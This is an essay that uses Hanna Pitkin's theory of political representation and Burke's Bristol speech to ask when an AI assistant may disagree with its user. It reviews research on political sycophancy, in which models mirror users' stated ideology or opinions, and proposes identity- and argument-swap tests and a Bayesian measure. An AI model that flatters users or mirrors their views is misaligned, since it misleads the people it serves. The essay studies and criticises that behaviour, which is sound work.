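# Responsiveness without mirroring as a standard for when an AI may disagree with its user

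## The dispute over following constituents or using judgment, and why it arises for AI assistants

Political theorists have long disputed what a representative should do when constituents want one thing and the representative thinks another would serve them better. The mandate view holds that a representative is a delegate who must do what constituents want, while the independence view holds that a representative is a trustee who must do what he or she judges best for them. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin answered that a representative may depart from constituents' wishes, but not persistently without a good explanation in terms of their interests.

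AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise a version of the same dispute. People ask them about political issues such as abortion and immigration, and often say what they think while asking. An assistant that always agrees with its user resembles a completely obedient delegate, while one that gives every user its own verdict resembles an unelected trustee.

### Burke at Bristol

The best-known case for a representative's independence is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to the House of Commons. Bristol's other seat had gone to Henry Cruger, whom an editor of the speech describes as a radical by the standards of the day. Cruger had spoken first and, if Burke understood him correctly, had told the voters that their instructions should bind their members.

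Burke agreed that constituents' wishes should carry great weight with a representative, and that he should always put their interest before his own. But Burke argued that a representative owed voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgment to their opinion.

Burke took this view because he thought governing was a matter of reason, which requires discussing a question before deciding it. Voters who issue binding instructions decide before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. He accepted that if governing were a matter of will, the voters' will ought to win, and Cruger would be right. He also argued that Parliament served one nation with one interest, so a member for Bristol should refuse to help Bristol get something plainly bad for everyone else.

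Burke's point about the nation applies less to an assistant advising one person on what to think. His point about judgment applies more easily, because a user who asks for an assessment and dictates its result has also decided before the discussion. But it applies only partly, since Burke assumed that the member hears arguments the voters miss. A language model has been trained on far more text about tax policy than most users will ever read, but it has no information about a user's job, town or family beyond what the user has told it.

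Burke acted on his view, and this caused so much discontent in Bristol that by 1780 he could not win there again. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Voters therefore still had a remedy against a representative who refused to take orders.

Writers have also defended positions between the two poles. Pitkin, whose book *The Concept of Representation* is still a common starting point for the subject according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, sets out a range of them, running from the strictest mandate to complete independence:

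1. The representative acts only on explicit instructions, and any use of discretion falls short of the ideal.
2. The representative has some discretion but must consult constituents before doing anything new or controversial, and then do as they wish or resign.
3. The representative does what he or she thinks constituents would want until instructions arrive, and then obeys.
4. The representative does what he or she thinks best, except where campaign promises or an election platform stand in the way.
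5. The representative is completely free once in office, and constituents have no right even to extract promises beforehand.

Much of an assistant's everyday work fits the third position easily. For example, the assistant drafts an email the way it guesses the user would want it, the user asks for something less stiff, and the assistant revises it. The position is harder to apply when the user asks for an opinion, because doing what the user wants could then mean claiming to believe whatever the user believes.

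### Wishes, interests and imitation

Both sides of the old dispute rely on a distinction between wishes and interests. People's wishes are what they say they want or believe now, while their interests are what is good for them, including having accurate information, whether or not they now want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists equate people's best interests with the preferences they express, while others appeal to objective standards. If interests are just expressed preferences, a trustee would have little room for independent judgment.

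Pitkin uses an example to distinguish serving a person's wishes or interests from imitating that person. Someone attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones himself would give up in frustration and probably choose badly, but nobody thinks his representative should do the same. Acting for Jones must therefore mean doing what he would want or what is good for him, not what he would do himself.

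An assistant that mirrors its user makes the mistake that Jones's stand-in avoids. Mirroring here means giving back a person's own opinion, or the opinion expected from their identity, because it is theirs. An assistant is not mirroring if it agrees with a user for reasons that would have persuaded it no matter who asked.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had language models act as both delegates and trustees. In the delegate condition, a model read an invented biography of an American voter and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, the model scored from 0 to 100 how well the same voter would fare after a "yes" and after a "no", over various time horizons, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. In one version, the model scored six successive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and the vote went to the option with the larger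 total of u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅. With α close to 1, the distant future counts for almost as much as the present.

On proposals where experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in water, putting more weight on the long term generally moved votes toward the experts' position. Among Republican profiles, agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. On proposals that divide experts, such as raising the minimum wage, votes moved toward the model's default position, the answer it gives when it knows nothing about the user. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own default 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a long-term trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63% and 83%. Averaged over the four models in the study, the match with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic profiles.

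Fulay and colleagues read this drift as bias, and they may be right. But low-income profiles also moved, from 54% to 76%, and several of the proposals would give poorer people housing, a pension or health care, so some of the movement could be a fair estimate of who gains. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the voters are invented and nobody can check what is good for them. The models are also old by now. The study does establish that a trustee has to get its idea of people's interests from somewhere, and that a model's own leanings are a likely source.

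### Sycophancy when there is no answer key

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user more than the evidence or the user's interests support. Researchers have used the word for different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorts the behaviours they describe by what the model defers to and how openly. A model can defer to a user's position, which may be verifiable (a date, a calculation) or subjective (an opinion, a value), or it can cater to the user's traits or emotions. It can do any of this explicitly, such as by endorsing an opinion outright, or implicitly, such as by leaving out the counterarguments. The table gives the number of papers on each kind, and a paper can appear in more than one cell.

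| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A contested question is a political or moral question on which informed people disagree, at least partly because their values differ. Agreeing too readily with a user on such a question therefore falls mostly under "subjective position", which has received less attention than outright agreement with factual errors.

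One likely reason is that factual errors are much easier to study. If a user insists that seven times eight is 54 and the model gives in, the researcher can count a failure. If a user says that the state should regulate abortion more strictly and the model agrees, the researcher can't yet count a failure, because the model might have taken the same position with any user. Ye and colleagues list ten ways in which researchers provoke and measure sycophancy. Four of them require a correct answer for comparison, and another four require one for some questions but not others. The two that never require one are signalling a user's political or social identity to see whether the answer shifts, and comparing a model's advice with what ordinary people say.

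Watching for shifts in a model's answers is a good way to catch mirroring. If a model favours stricter abortion law for a user who sounds conservative and looser law for one who sounds liberal, it is mirroring, and we can tell without settling the abortion question. But the comparison doesn't show which user got the worse answer, or what the model should have told either of them. One proposed repair, which Ye and colleagues report, counts as sycophantic any shift toward the user that is larger than a perfectly rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. Someone then has to decide what that reasoner believed before seeing the evidence, and on abortion people will disagree about that too.

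Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, try to define sycophancy without relying on factual error. They call a response sycophantic when the user has given a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, the response shifts toward that cue, and the shift compromises accuracy, independent reasoning or proper correction. To check for this compromise, they suggest asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different.

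This test is useful in many cases because it does not count warmth or honest agreement as sycophancy. It is less useful on a contested question such as abortion, where two knowledgeable and honest advisers would say materially different things if one cared most about personal liberty and the other about protecting the unborn. The test cannot be used to decide whether an assistant should say "I agree" on such a question, but it can still identify an answer that conceals the existence of serious arguments on the other side, because neither adviser would do that.

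### What the experts call sycophantic

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written one of the reviewed papers. Of those surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. But they disagreed when rating 24 short descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The average ratings were stable, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

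Some of that disagreement may come from the scale. Ratings varied most on behaviours such as correcting errors in the user's input, which hardly any researcher would consider sycophantic, and five respondents said they were unsure what the negative end of the scale meant. The sample is also skewed toward universities (84%) and the United States (68%).

The averages are more helpful, and several bear directly on political conversation. Changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user pushes back had the highest average, at 2.13. Selecting information to support the user's stated opinion followed at 1.75, and going along with the user's reading of a subjective matter without presenting other plausible views averaged 1.11. Explicit and implicit deference to a user's position averaged almost the same, at 1.13 and 1.20, so the experts still object when an assistant never says "I agree"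 but leaves out the other side. They consider it fairly harmless to copy the user's style of communication, which averaged −0.27.

Burke told the voters of Bristol that they did not wish for a flatterer. But 74.5% of the experts think users prefer sycophantic responses, and 88.7% think training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. Bristol's voters could replace Burke, but if the experts are right about users, that remedy works badly for AI assistants, because users who dislike being contradicted can switch to another assistant, and the one that agrees more will gain users.

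Suppose a café owner tells an assistant that raising the minimum wage would be a mistake because she could not afford to keep her two youngest employees, and asks whether it agrees. A mirroring assistant replies, "Yes, I agree. Owners like you see what these laws do to small businesses, and politicians never listen." If a warehouse worker had complained that the minimum wage was far too low, the same assistant would have agreed with him just as warmly, so the café owner learns nothing about the minimum wage from its agreement. An assistant that simply follows its own judgment replies, "No. I think the minimum wage should go up. Full-time work ought to pay enough to live on, and that matters more than a few lost jobs." This assistant would give the warehouse worker the same opinion, so it isn't flattering her. But its reply doesn't address the reason she gave, and would have been the same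 if she hadn't mentioned her employees.

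## Pitkin's argument and what her standard requires

Neither assistant in the café example would satisfy Pitkin, because one offers no judgment of its own and the other judges without considering what the café owner said. In *The Concept of Representation*, Pitkin rules out the political versions of both faults, and her argument against them shows why she asks representatives for explanations.

### The argument

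Pitkin starts from the meaning of the word "represent", which is to make something present although it is not literally there. She asks when ordinary speakers would apply the word to someone acting for others and when they would not, because she thinks its meaning already contains some of the representative's duties. Her conclusions are therefore about what counts as representing at all, and a legislator could satisfy all of them and still be bad at the job.

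The rule that representatives should do what the people they represent would do fails even when there is only one person to represent, as the example of Jones and the financial conference shows. With a whole constituency, the rule is hard even to understand. A member of Parliament can perhaps vote as most constituents would, but she also has to bargain, make speeches and think problems through, and she can't do those things as if she were several hundred thousand people.

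If copying is ruled out, the mandate view and the independence view remain. Pitkin argues that either one, taken to its limit, stops being representation.

Suppose a village sends a man to a regional meeting with a sealed ballot, and he hands it in. It would be strange to say that he acted for the villagers, because he only delivered their vote. A legislator who only ever carries out instructions is in the same position. Her constituents are acting through her, and nobody is there to act for them when something comes up that their instructions don't cover.

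A governor who never consults the inhabitants of his province may still build good roads and keep the water clean. But the inhabitants have no part in what he does, so it would also be strange to call him their representative, and stranger still if he regularly did the opposite of what they asked. Pitkin would call him a representative in name only.

Pitkin concludes that each side of the old dispute is partly right. The representative must act, but the people represented must somehow be acting through him, so "there must be no serious persistent conflict between them" (quoted in Andeweg and Thomassen, *Modes of Political Representation*, 2005).

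For Pitkin, a representative's duty is to constituents' interests, but their wishes are relevant to what those interests are, because people normally want what is good for them. She therefore treats a conflict between the representative's judgment and the constituents' wishes as a warning sign that somebody may well have made a mistake. The constituents may not have heard about something, or the representative may have misunderstood how they live. The representative can't tell which without looking for the reason, so the disagreement creates a duty to find it.

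Much of the argument depends on this step, which works better on some subjects than on others. Fishermen who say that a new rule will bankrupt them know what they owe on their boats. If the same fishermen want the central bank to cut interest rates, their wish is weaker evidence of their interests. Moral questions are harder still, because someone who wants to abolish the death penalty is usually not thinking of her own welfare. A gap between her wish and her interests wouldn't suggest that anyone had made a mistake.

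### The formula on pages 209 and 210

Pitkin summarizes these results at the start of her final chapter. She argues that representing means acting in the interest of the represented, in a way that responds to them. The representative must act independently and use judgment. The represented must also be capable of acting and judging for themselves, rather than merely being cared for. The representative and the represented may therefore conflict, but this should not normally happen, and it needs explaining when it does. The representative must not be persistently at odds with constituents' wishes without a good explanation of why what they wish for would not serve their interest.

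For example, a member of Parliament might represent a fishing town where scientists report that the local cod stock is collapsing. The town wants to keep the present catch limit, but the member votes to cut it.

Pitkin's standard requires **independent action**, so the member must have made up her own mind. If she voted for the cut because her party told her to, she went against the town without using any judgment on its behalf. A colleague who votes to keep the limit purely because the town wants it also falls short, because mirroring the town involves no judgment of his own. The demand for an explanation wouldn't expose this, since he is in conflict with nobody and never has to explain himself. For the same reason, an AI assistant that agrees with everybody would pass any test that covered only how it handles disagreement.

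**Constituents who can judge.** The town's voters are adults with a view about cod, and the member has to treat that view as one that might be right. Parents can overrule a small child without failing the child because they are guardians, but the member is not the voters' guardian. The requirement that constituents be able to judge restricts her as well as describing them. If she could dismiss the voters as incompetent whenever they disagreed with her, she would never owe them an explanation.

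Pitkin's wording contains two thresholds, normal agreement and no persistent conflict. Under the first, a single vote against the town calls for an explanation. Under the second, one unexplained vote would not stop the member from being the town's representative, but a long run of them would. Pitkin does not say how many votes make a long run.

**A good reason in terms of their interest**
The member might tell the town that unless the catch limit is cut, there will be no cod left in five years. That explanation concerns the town's interest and identifies what is wrong with the wish. She might instead say that she has studied fisheries longer than they have, which may be true but gives them no reason to think the present limit is bad for them. Or she might say that the country has to honour a fishing treaty with its neighbours. That could be an excellent reason for the vote, but it concerns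 other people's interests.

Elsewhere in the book Pitkin allows reasons like the treaty. The political scientists Jensen and Slothuus, in *Is responsible political leadership possible in high-speed democratic societies?*, quote her conclusion on page 224 that representatives should look after the public interest and respond to public opinion, "except insofar as non-responsiveness can be justified in terms of the public interest". That version suits a legislature, which decides for everybody. A better model for an assistant talking to one user is the version on pages 209 and 210, which suits someone acting for particular people. Suppose a developer wanted its assistant to talk users out of an opinion because society would be better off if fewer people held it. The developer could appeal to page 224, but not to the earlier version unless the users themselves stood to gain.

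Pitkin asks for a good explanation. She doesn't require that constituents accept it, or that they could accept it, and readers who include either condition are adding to her standard. On her wording, a member who gives the town sound reasons meets the standard even if the town boos her. If the reasons must also be ones the town could accept, a sound argument could fail because it rests on something the fishermen firmly reject. There is a case for the addition, though it can't rest on Pitkin's authority. She doesn't say who decides whether an explanation is good, and a representative who judges her own explanation will usually approve it.

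Later writers have also cited Pitkin for half of what she said. Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, in *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation*, cite her book when they define representation as "acting in the best interest of the public", but this definition leaves out responsiveness. Matsusaka (2026), describing what many empirical researchers seem to have in mind, credits her with the line that "the representative must vote as a majority of his constituents would". She did write those words, but she was spelling out the advice to copy one's constituents in order to question it. Depending on which citation they read, someone new to Pitkin could mistake her for a trustee theorist or a delegate theorist.

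### What the outer limits leave open

Pitkin says her formula sets only outer limits, and that many views of a representative's job fit inside them. She doesn't think it tells anyone how to vote on cod. Which of these views a person holds depends on what she calls "metapolitics", meaning that person's wider ideas about what political questions are like, how able rulers are compared with the people they rule, and what human beings and societies are like.

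Burke is her main example. Her chapter on him, excerpted on Great Thinkers' page for *The Concept of Representation*, connects his view of representation with his view of society. Burke thought inequality was natural and that a well-ordered society had a genuine elite at the top, because most people could not govern themselves. He also thought Parliament could represent a city that elected no members, such as Birmingham, because members from other trading towns could look after its interest. Someone with these beliefs will want legislators to use their own judgment, while someone who thinks voters are about as wise as politicians, and that politics is mostly about choosing how to live, will want voters to control legislators more closely.

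Burke's picture of the public is hard to fit within Pitkin's limits, since she requires constituents who can judge for themselves. His conduct fit this requirement better than his theory did. He argued with the voters of Bristol in person, which would have been pointless if they could not follow an argument.

Pitkin thinks political questions involve both facts and values, which places them between two extremes. At one extreme are engineering problems, where experts can find the answers and consulting the public is pointless, and at the other are choices between ice cream flavours, where a representative has nothing to judge. Economists can study how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose, for example, but those studies can't establish how many lost jobs would be too many to accept in return for better pay. On such a question an assistant can contribute something beyond the user's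 opinion, but it can't claim an expert's authority over the whole answer.

Leaving so much to people's wider views raises the problem of whose views should count. Andeweg and Thomassen report surveys that asked Dutch members of parliament (in 2001) and Dutch voters (in 2002 and 2003) whether it mattered more, in politicians' relationship with voters, to translate citizens' views into policy as accurately as possible or to seek support for their own party's views. Of the members who answered, 67% chose seeking support. In the three voter surveys, between 76% and 85% of those who answered chose translating citizens' views. Representatives thus saw the job differently from the people they represented. The surveys were a year or two apart and a new populist party had appeared in between, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a wide gap.

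Dutch voters who dislike how politicians view the job of a representative can vote for someone else. An AI assistant's developer decides how much independence the assistant has before the conversation starts, unless it lets the user decide. Pitkin's outer limits don't determine whether the developer should make that decision or leave it to the user.

### Does the standard resolve the dispute?

Andeweg and Thomassen read Pitkin as having shown that the dispute has no answer. They quote the political scientists Converse and Pierce, who imagined scoring legislators from 0 (ignores what the district wants) to 1 (always follows the district's instructions). Converse and Pierce expected few real legislators to score much below 0.30 or above 0.70. If Converse and Pierce are right, almost no legislator holds either of the two positions Pitkin ruled out.

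The Dutch interviews support the same conclusion. Interviewers asked whether members should vote according to their party's voters or their own views. In 1972, 71% of those interviewed chose their own views and 22% said it depends. By 2001, each of these answers got 40%. Some members who picked a side complained about having to, and one called it "a silly question".

This objection is right that the standard does not put anyone at a particular point on the scale. But the scale measures how often legislators go against their districts, and Pitkin cares about why they do it. Suppose two legislators both score 0.5, but one told her voters each time why she had gone against them and what they stood to gain, while the other never gave a reason. Only the first meets Pitkin's standard.

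Pitkin puts the burden of explanation on the representative who departs from constituents' wishes, and she says what kind of explanation will do. Two honest people could still apply her standard to the same vote and disagree about whether the reason was good enough. Most real arguments about representatives are disagreements of this kind, so I think her standard resolves only the smaller part of the quarrel.

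Another complaint is that the standard rests on a paradox, because it requires constituents to be both present and absent. According to Suzanne Dovi's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on political representation, Pitkin recommends keeping this paradox. Representatives keep their autonomy by making decisions based on their own understanding of constituents' interests, and constituents keep theirs because their preferences count when they evaluate the representative. Dovi objects that this depends on constituents having objective interests, and that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify them.

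In *Acknowledging & Engaging Agency*, Lyon is more pessimistic about autonomy. Lyon argues that the relationship seems built to compromise both parties' autonomy, except at the extremes, where one controls the other completely and so treats the other as an object.

Gurza Lavalle gives the best reply in *Beyond the Paradox in Pitkin for a Dual Conception of Representation*, arguing that representation consists of this tension. It needs two parties who can each act, neither of whom can be reduced to the other. Removing the tension would mean removing one of the parties, so there would no longer be any representation.

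The paradox also looks less serious in an ordinary case. A lawyer makes her client present in court while he is at home, because his interests and instructions shape what she says there. He is physically absent but present in a different sense, so there is no contradiction. The lawyer and client each give up some freedom, as Lyon says, but having to answer her client's objections doesn't make the lawyer an object. This reply doesn't answer Dovi's own complaint that a representative who can define constituents' interests however she likes can justify any departure from their wishes.

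The libertarian philosopher Gerard Casey attacks a later part of the book, where Pitkin admits that a politician acts for a group with no single interest, most of whom seem to have no definite will on political questions. She concludes that politics is representative because of how the whole system works, not because of any single act by one participant. Casey, in *In What Way Are Political Representatives Representative?*, calls this "a counsel of despair". He argues that if nobody can explain how one politician represents people, calling the whole system their representative explains nothing.

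Casey concludes too quickly, because a system can do things that none of its members can do alone, as when a choir sings a four-part harmony. He is right about the difficulty, but it is much smaller for an assistant, because the café owner is one person and has just said what she thinks. But the assistant lacks the system Pitkin relied on. When a member of Parliament makes a bad argument, an opponent can answer it and reporters may be listening. In the café owner's conversation, nobody presents the other side unless the assistant does.

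### From acting for someone to answering a question

Pitkin wrote about people who act for others, which some AI systems also do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a paper on AI agents that act for people, distinguishes agents that serve as a client's representative from those that serve as a tool. Because others treat a representative's actions as done in the client's place, the paper says a representative has a special duty to portray the client faithfully and to be faithful to how the client would act.

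That duty can be reconciled with Pitkin's rejection of imitation in the case of Jones. His confusion over figures is a weakness he would be glad to lose. If he also hates gambling with his savings, that may be a value he stands by. His stand-in at the conference should respect his dislike of gambling without copying his confusion.

An assistant that tells the café owner what it thinks about the minimum wage is not representing her to anyone, and nobody will mistake its opinion for hers. Her "wishes" also differ in kind from the fishermen's. The fishermen wanted their member of Parliament to do something, while the café owner believes that raising the minimum wage would be a mistake and asked whether the assistant agrees. An honest "no" answers her question. It goes against her wishes only if these include her opinion, or her hope that the assistant will share it.

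Pitkin's standard therefore has to be extended to cover this case, which is reasonable because her argument for it still applies. Representatives who go against their constituents' wishes owe them an explanation partly because those wishes may reflect something the representative has missed. The café owner's opinion may do the same, since she knows what her two youngest employees cost and the assistant doesn't.

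Fulay and colleagues group together AI systems that make decisions on our behalf and systems that make recommendations, but the difference is important for Pitkin's standard. As Przeworski and colleagues point out, governments enforce rules even against the wishes of the people concerned. A fisherman who disagrees when Parliament cuts the catch limit has to obey or risk a fine, whereas the café owner can ignore the assistant if it thinks the minimum wage should go up.

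An assistant's answer binds no one, so the assistant needs less justification for disagreeing than a legislator needs for voting against her district. Disagreeing also isn't paternalistic in itself. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites an influential account that defines paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy, without their consent, because one believes it will benefit them. Telling the café owner that she is wrong doesn't interfere with her running her business or voting as she likes. Quietly leaving out the best arguments for her side to lead her to the right view would be much closer to paternalism.

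The standard has to be stricter for an assistant in another way, because an assistant's answer acts directly on the user's beliefs. The fishermen's opinions can serve as a check on their member of Parliament because her vote doesn't change what they think. But if an assistant persuades the café owner, the conflict is over, whether or not its reasons were good. A very persuasive assistant could avoid persistent conflict with its users by changing their minds.

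Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, describes a version of this problem in politics. Researchers expect democracies to respond to people's preferences, then find that those preferences depend on context. If the way politicians put a question helps determine what people want, doing what people want is weaker evidence of good representation than it seems. But a politician's opponents can usually hear a speech and reply to it, whereas the assistant talks to the café owner alone and can fit its case to whatever she has just told it.

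This gives a second purpose to Pitkin's requirement that the represented be able to judge for themselves. A legislator's vote has little effect on her constituents' ability to judge, but an assistant's answers can give the user practice in judging or let that ability weaken. Pitkin later came to believe that representative government had weakened citizens' judgment. In her account, they handed public affairs over to professionals, got no practice in politics, and ended up feeling too ignorant to judge what was done in their name. A café owner who habitually asked an assistant for verdicts could also lose practice and come to feel too ignorant to judge, even if every verdict were sound.

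An assistant can therefore tell the café owner "I disagree" more freely than a member of Parliament can vote against a town. But it has to take more care over what it says next. It should give reasons she can check against what she knows about her business, and tell her how a well-informed opponent of a higher minimum wage would reply.

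## How an assistant can respond to a user without copying the user's opinion

A representative can meet Pitkin's demand for responsiveness without agreeing with the people represented. In the closing chapter of *The Concept of Representation*, she describes responsiveness as a kind of readiness. The people represented may not have expressed, or even formed, any wishes. The representative need not be responding all the time, but "there must be a constant condition of responsiveness, of potential readiness to respond".

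A member of Parliament who gets no letters from the fishing town for a year is still responsive if a letter about the harbour would change what she does or get a reasoned answer. A colleague who votes the way his town wants every week may be less responsive, if he just happens to share the town's opinions and would throw away any letter that contradicted them.

Readiness is hard to observe. If an assistant agrees with the café owner that raising the minimum wage would be a mistake, its reply may look the same whether it weighed her reason or copied her conclusion. To tell which it did, we need to know what it would have said if she had told it something else.

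### Deputies and proxies

*Representation, Responsive and Indicative*, by the philosopher Philip Pettit (2010), distinguishes two ways a representative can think like the people represented. A responsive deputy thinks or acts as she does because the people she represents think as they do, so she changes course if they change their minds. An indicative proxy resembles the people he represents, so his thinking is evidence of what they think, or would think if they looked into the matter. The members of a citizens' assembly chosen by lot are proxies. They receive no instructions, which would make them worse evidence of public opinion.

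An assistant can end up agreeing with its user as a proxy or as a deputy. If the café owner mentions her business and the assistant guesses that small employers oppose a higher minimum wage, it is acting as a proxy, although it doesn't resemble her in any relevant way. If she states her opinion and the assistant adopts it, it is acting as a deputy who treats opinions as orders. Pettit's deputy is closer to what Pitkin wants, because what the represented person says affects what the representative does. But the café owner's argument and payroll could also affect the assistant's answer, and both are more informative than her opinion.

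Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, divide a politician's responsive actions into three kinds:

- listening, which means staying informed about what citizens think
- explaining, which means giving a credible justification for a decision
- adapting, which means moving the decision toward majority opinion

They reason that if elected representatives are free to depart from voters' instructions, but good representation still requires them to be responsive, they must be able to respond in ways other than adapting to what voters want. In their experiment, listening and explaining did more than adapting to make Swedes accept unwelcome decisions.

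An assistant listens to the café owner by taking in what she said about her two youngest employees, and by asking what they earn if its answer depends on that. It explains by giving her reasons she can check. Adapting is harder to apply here, because there is no majority in a conversation with one person. When she asks for an opinion, the assistant should move toward what her reasons support, even if that is away from what she believes. Suppose she mentions that every café in town pays the minimum wage. An increase would then raise her competitors' costs along with hers, and they could all raise their prices together. A responsive assistant would point out that this is a reason to worry less about the increase, even though it counts against her view.

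Listening is the easiest of the three to fake. The listening condition in the Swedish experiment included a statement by politicians that they had followed the debate closely. An assistant can likewise open every reply with "I understand your concern for your employees" and then write what it would have written anyway.

### Changing one thing at a time

A better test is to ask an assistant the same question in several fresh conversations, changing one feature of the user's message each time. The table shows how this could work for the café owner's question about the minimum wage.

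| What changes | One version | Another version | What a responsive assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her stated identity | "I'm a conservative." | "I'm a progressive." | Gives the same assessment |
| Her argument | "Politicians shouldn't tell me what to pay." | "My customers can walk to cafés in the next state, where wages won't rise." | Answers the argument she gave, and may reach a different conclusion |
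| Her situation | Both employees earn the minimum. | Both already earn well above it. | Changes what it says about her café |

A mirroring assistant changes its answer according to the user's identity. It may also ignore the user's argument and situation, since it can work out what the user wants to hear without them. An assistant that always gives the same opinion isn't influenced by the user's identity, but it does ignore the argument and the situation. An evaluation that only checks whether conservatives and progressives get the same answer would still give that assistant a perfect score.

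Different answers to different users may be fair, because a user's identity sometimes gives the assistant relevant facts. For example, the assistant can infer from "I'm a nurse" or "I own a café" which effects of a wage law would reach the user. A tester can control for this by stating the relevant facts in both versions of the prompt and checking whether the stated identity still changes the answer.

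The argument comparison also has to include bad arguments and arguments for the other side. If the assistant shifts its view toward the user's whenever the user offers an argument, however poor, it is still mirroring. The assistant should respond to a poor argument without changing its conclusion. Two equally good arguments on opposite sides should shift its view about equally far in opposite directions.

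### How far an answer should move

Opinions are a kind of evidence. If the café owner believes that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs, her belief makes that outcome slightly more likely, so an assistant that moves a little toward her view may be reasoning well. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to separate reasonable movement from sycophancy.

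Their formula can be applied to the factual part of her question. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the increase would cost jobs in the town's cafés within a year. She then asserts that it would. Café owners tend to fear higher wages whether or not the fear is justified, so suppose she had a 60% chance of saying this if it is true and a 50% chance if it is false. Her assertion is then 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true, and the assistant's new probability should be

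(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Suppose a user's evidence justifies raising the assistant's confidence in a claim from 50% to 55%. If the assistant moves to 80% instead, it treats her as four times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false. Her evidence doesn't support the additional 25 points, which are mirroring.

The same arithmetic explains why the assistant should respond differently to identity, arguments and facts. The café owner is about as likely to be a conservative whether or not the increase would cost jobs, so learning that she is one should not change the assistant's estimate. An argument it has already taken into account shouldn't change the estimate either, and an assertion counts once however often she repeats it. But her statements about her own café are strong evidence. If she is nine times as likely to say "I would have to let two people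 go" when it is true as when it is false, her saying so should raise the assistant's probability that it is true from 50% to 90%.

This method can't settle whether the minimum wage should rise, because that also depends on values, and there is no agreed way to estimate how likely the café owner would be to hold her opinion if it were "true". The Bayesian test therefore applies only to the factual beliefs behind a contested question. The simpler comparison of what the assistant tells different users covers the values.

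Someone also has to choose the numbers, and 1.2 was only an assumption. Atwell and colleagues avoid this problem by using a control. They ask a model for a probability when nobody has given an opinion, then when a stranger with a common first name believes the outcome will occur, and then when the user believes it. The stranger and the user express the same opinion, so if the probability shifts more for the user, the extra shift looks like deference. This assumes that the user knows no more than the stranger. The assumption is fair in their tasks, such as predicting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action in a short story is moral, but it would be unfair to the café owner if the question were about her own payroll.

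All six models for which this measure is reported moved further for the user than for the stranger, but the size of the difference varied greatly. If a model gave 50% after hearing the stranger's opinion, replacing the stranger with "I" would, on average, take Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini to about 52% and the smallest Llama model to about 76%. The stranger's opinion affected GPT-4o mini much more than this replacement did, and would by itself take the model from 50% to about 58%.

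Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with their own estimates of the other evidence. When a model had overreacted to that evidence, adding the user's opinion generally made its error worse. When it had underreacted, the user's opinion pushed it closer to the consistent answer by accident. A model that underreacts to evidence can therefore become more accurate by shifting toward its user's opinion, so a fall in errors doesn't show that it has stopped mirroring.

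In one attempt to fix the problem, they trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. This almost eliminated the model's extra movement toward the user's opinion, but partly by making it defer more to strangers. A stranger's opinion, which had hardly moved the original model, now moved the trained model from 50% to about 66%.

### When users say who they are

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) ran the identity comparison on ten models. It took questions on ten contested topics from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and put a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education across 2,700 profiles, while the questions stayed the same.

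When the biography called the user a liberal, every model with enough data moved in the liberal direction, and a conservative label moved every model the other way. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education, so the models reacted mostly to what users said about their politics and much less to stereotypes about how people of a given race or age tend to vote.

This is mirroring by the test above, because users who call themselves liberal add no argument and no fact about their situation. The same shift toward users' declared ideology also occurs outside these three countries. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite work by Soares and others, who found it across many models in Brazil.

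Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the effects of a user's political identity and opinion separately. They used GPT-4.1 to write 450 short news events, each containing evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. In one, stricter air quality rules bring a 22% rise in new renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in factories' compliance costs. Thirteen models then commented on each event under four conditions: with no information about the user, with the user's political type, with the user's opinion, and with both the type and the opinion. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the thirteen, scored the comments from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

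A model that moved a lot toward users' opinions did not necessarily move much toward their identities, and vice versa. A developer who tests only one of these could release an assistant that keeps its position when a user argues for lower taxes but changes it when the user's profile says "Committed Conservative". When users gave both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

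Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models political personas. The personas changed the models' initial positions but had little effect on how far they moved toward the user's. An assistant can evidently have its own opinions and still adjust them to suit each user, so giving it firmer opinions would not fix mirroring.

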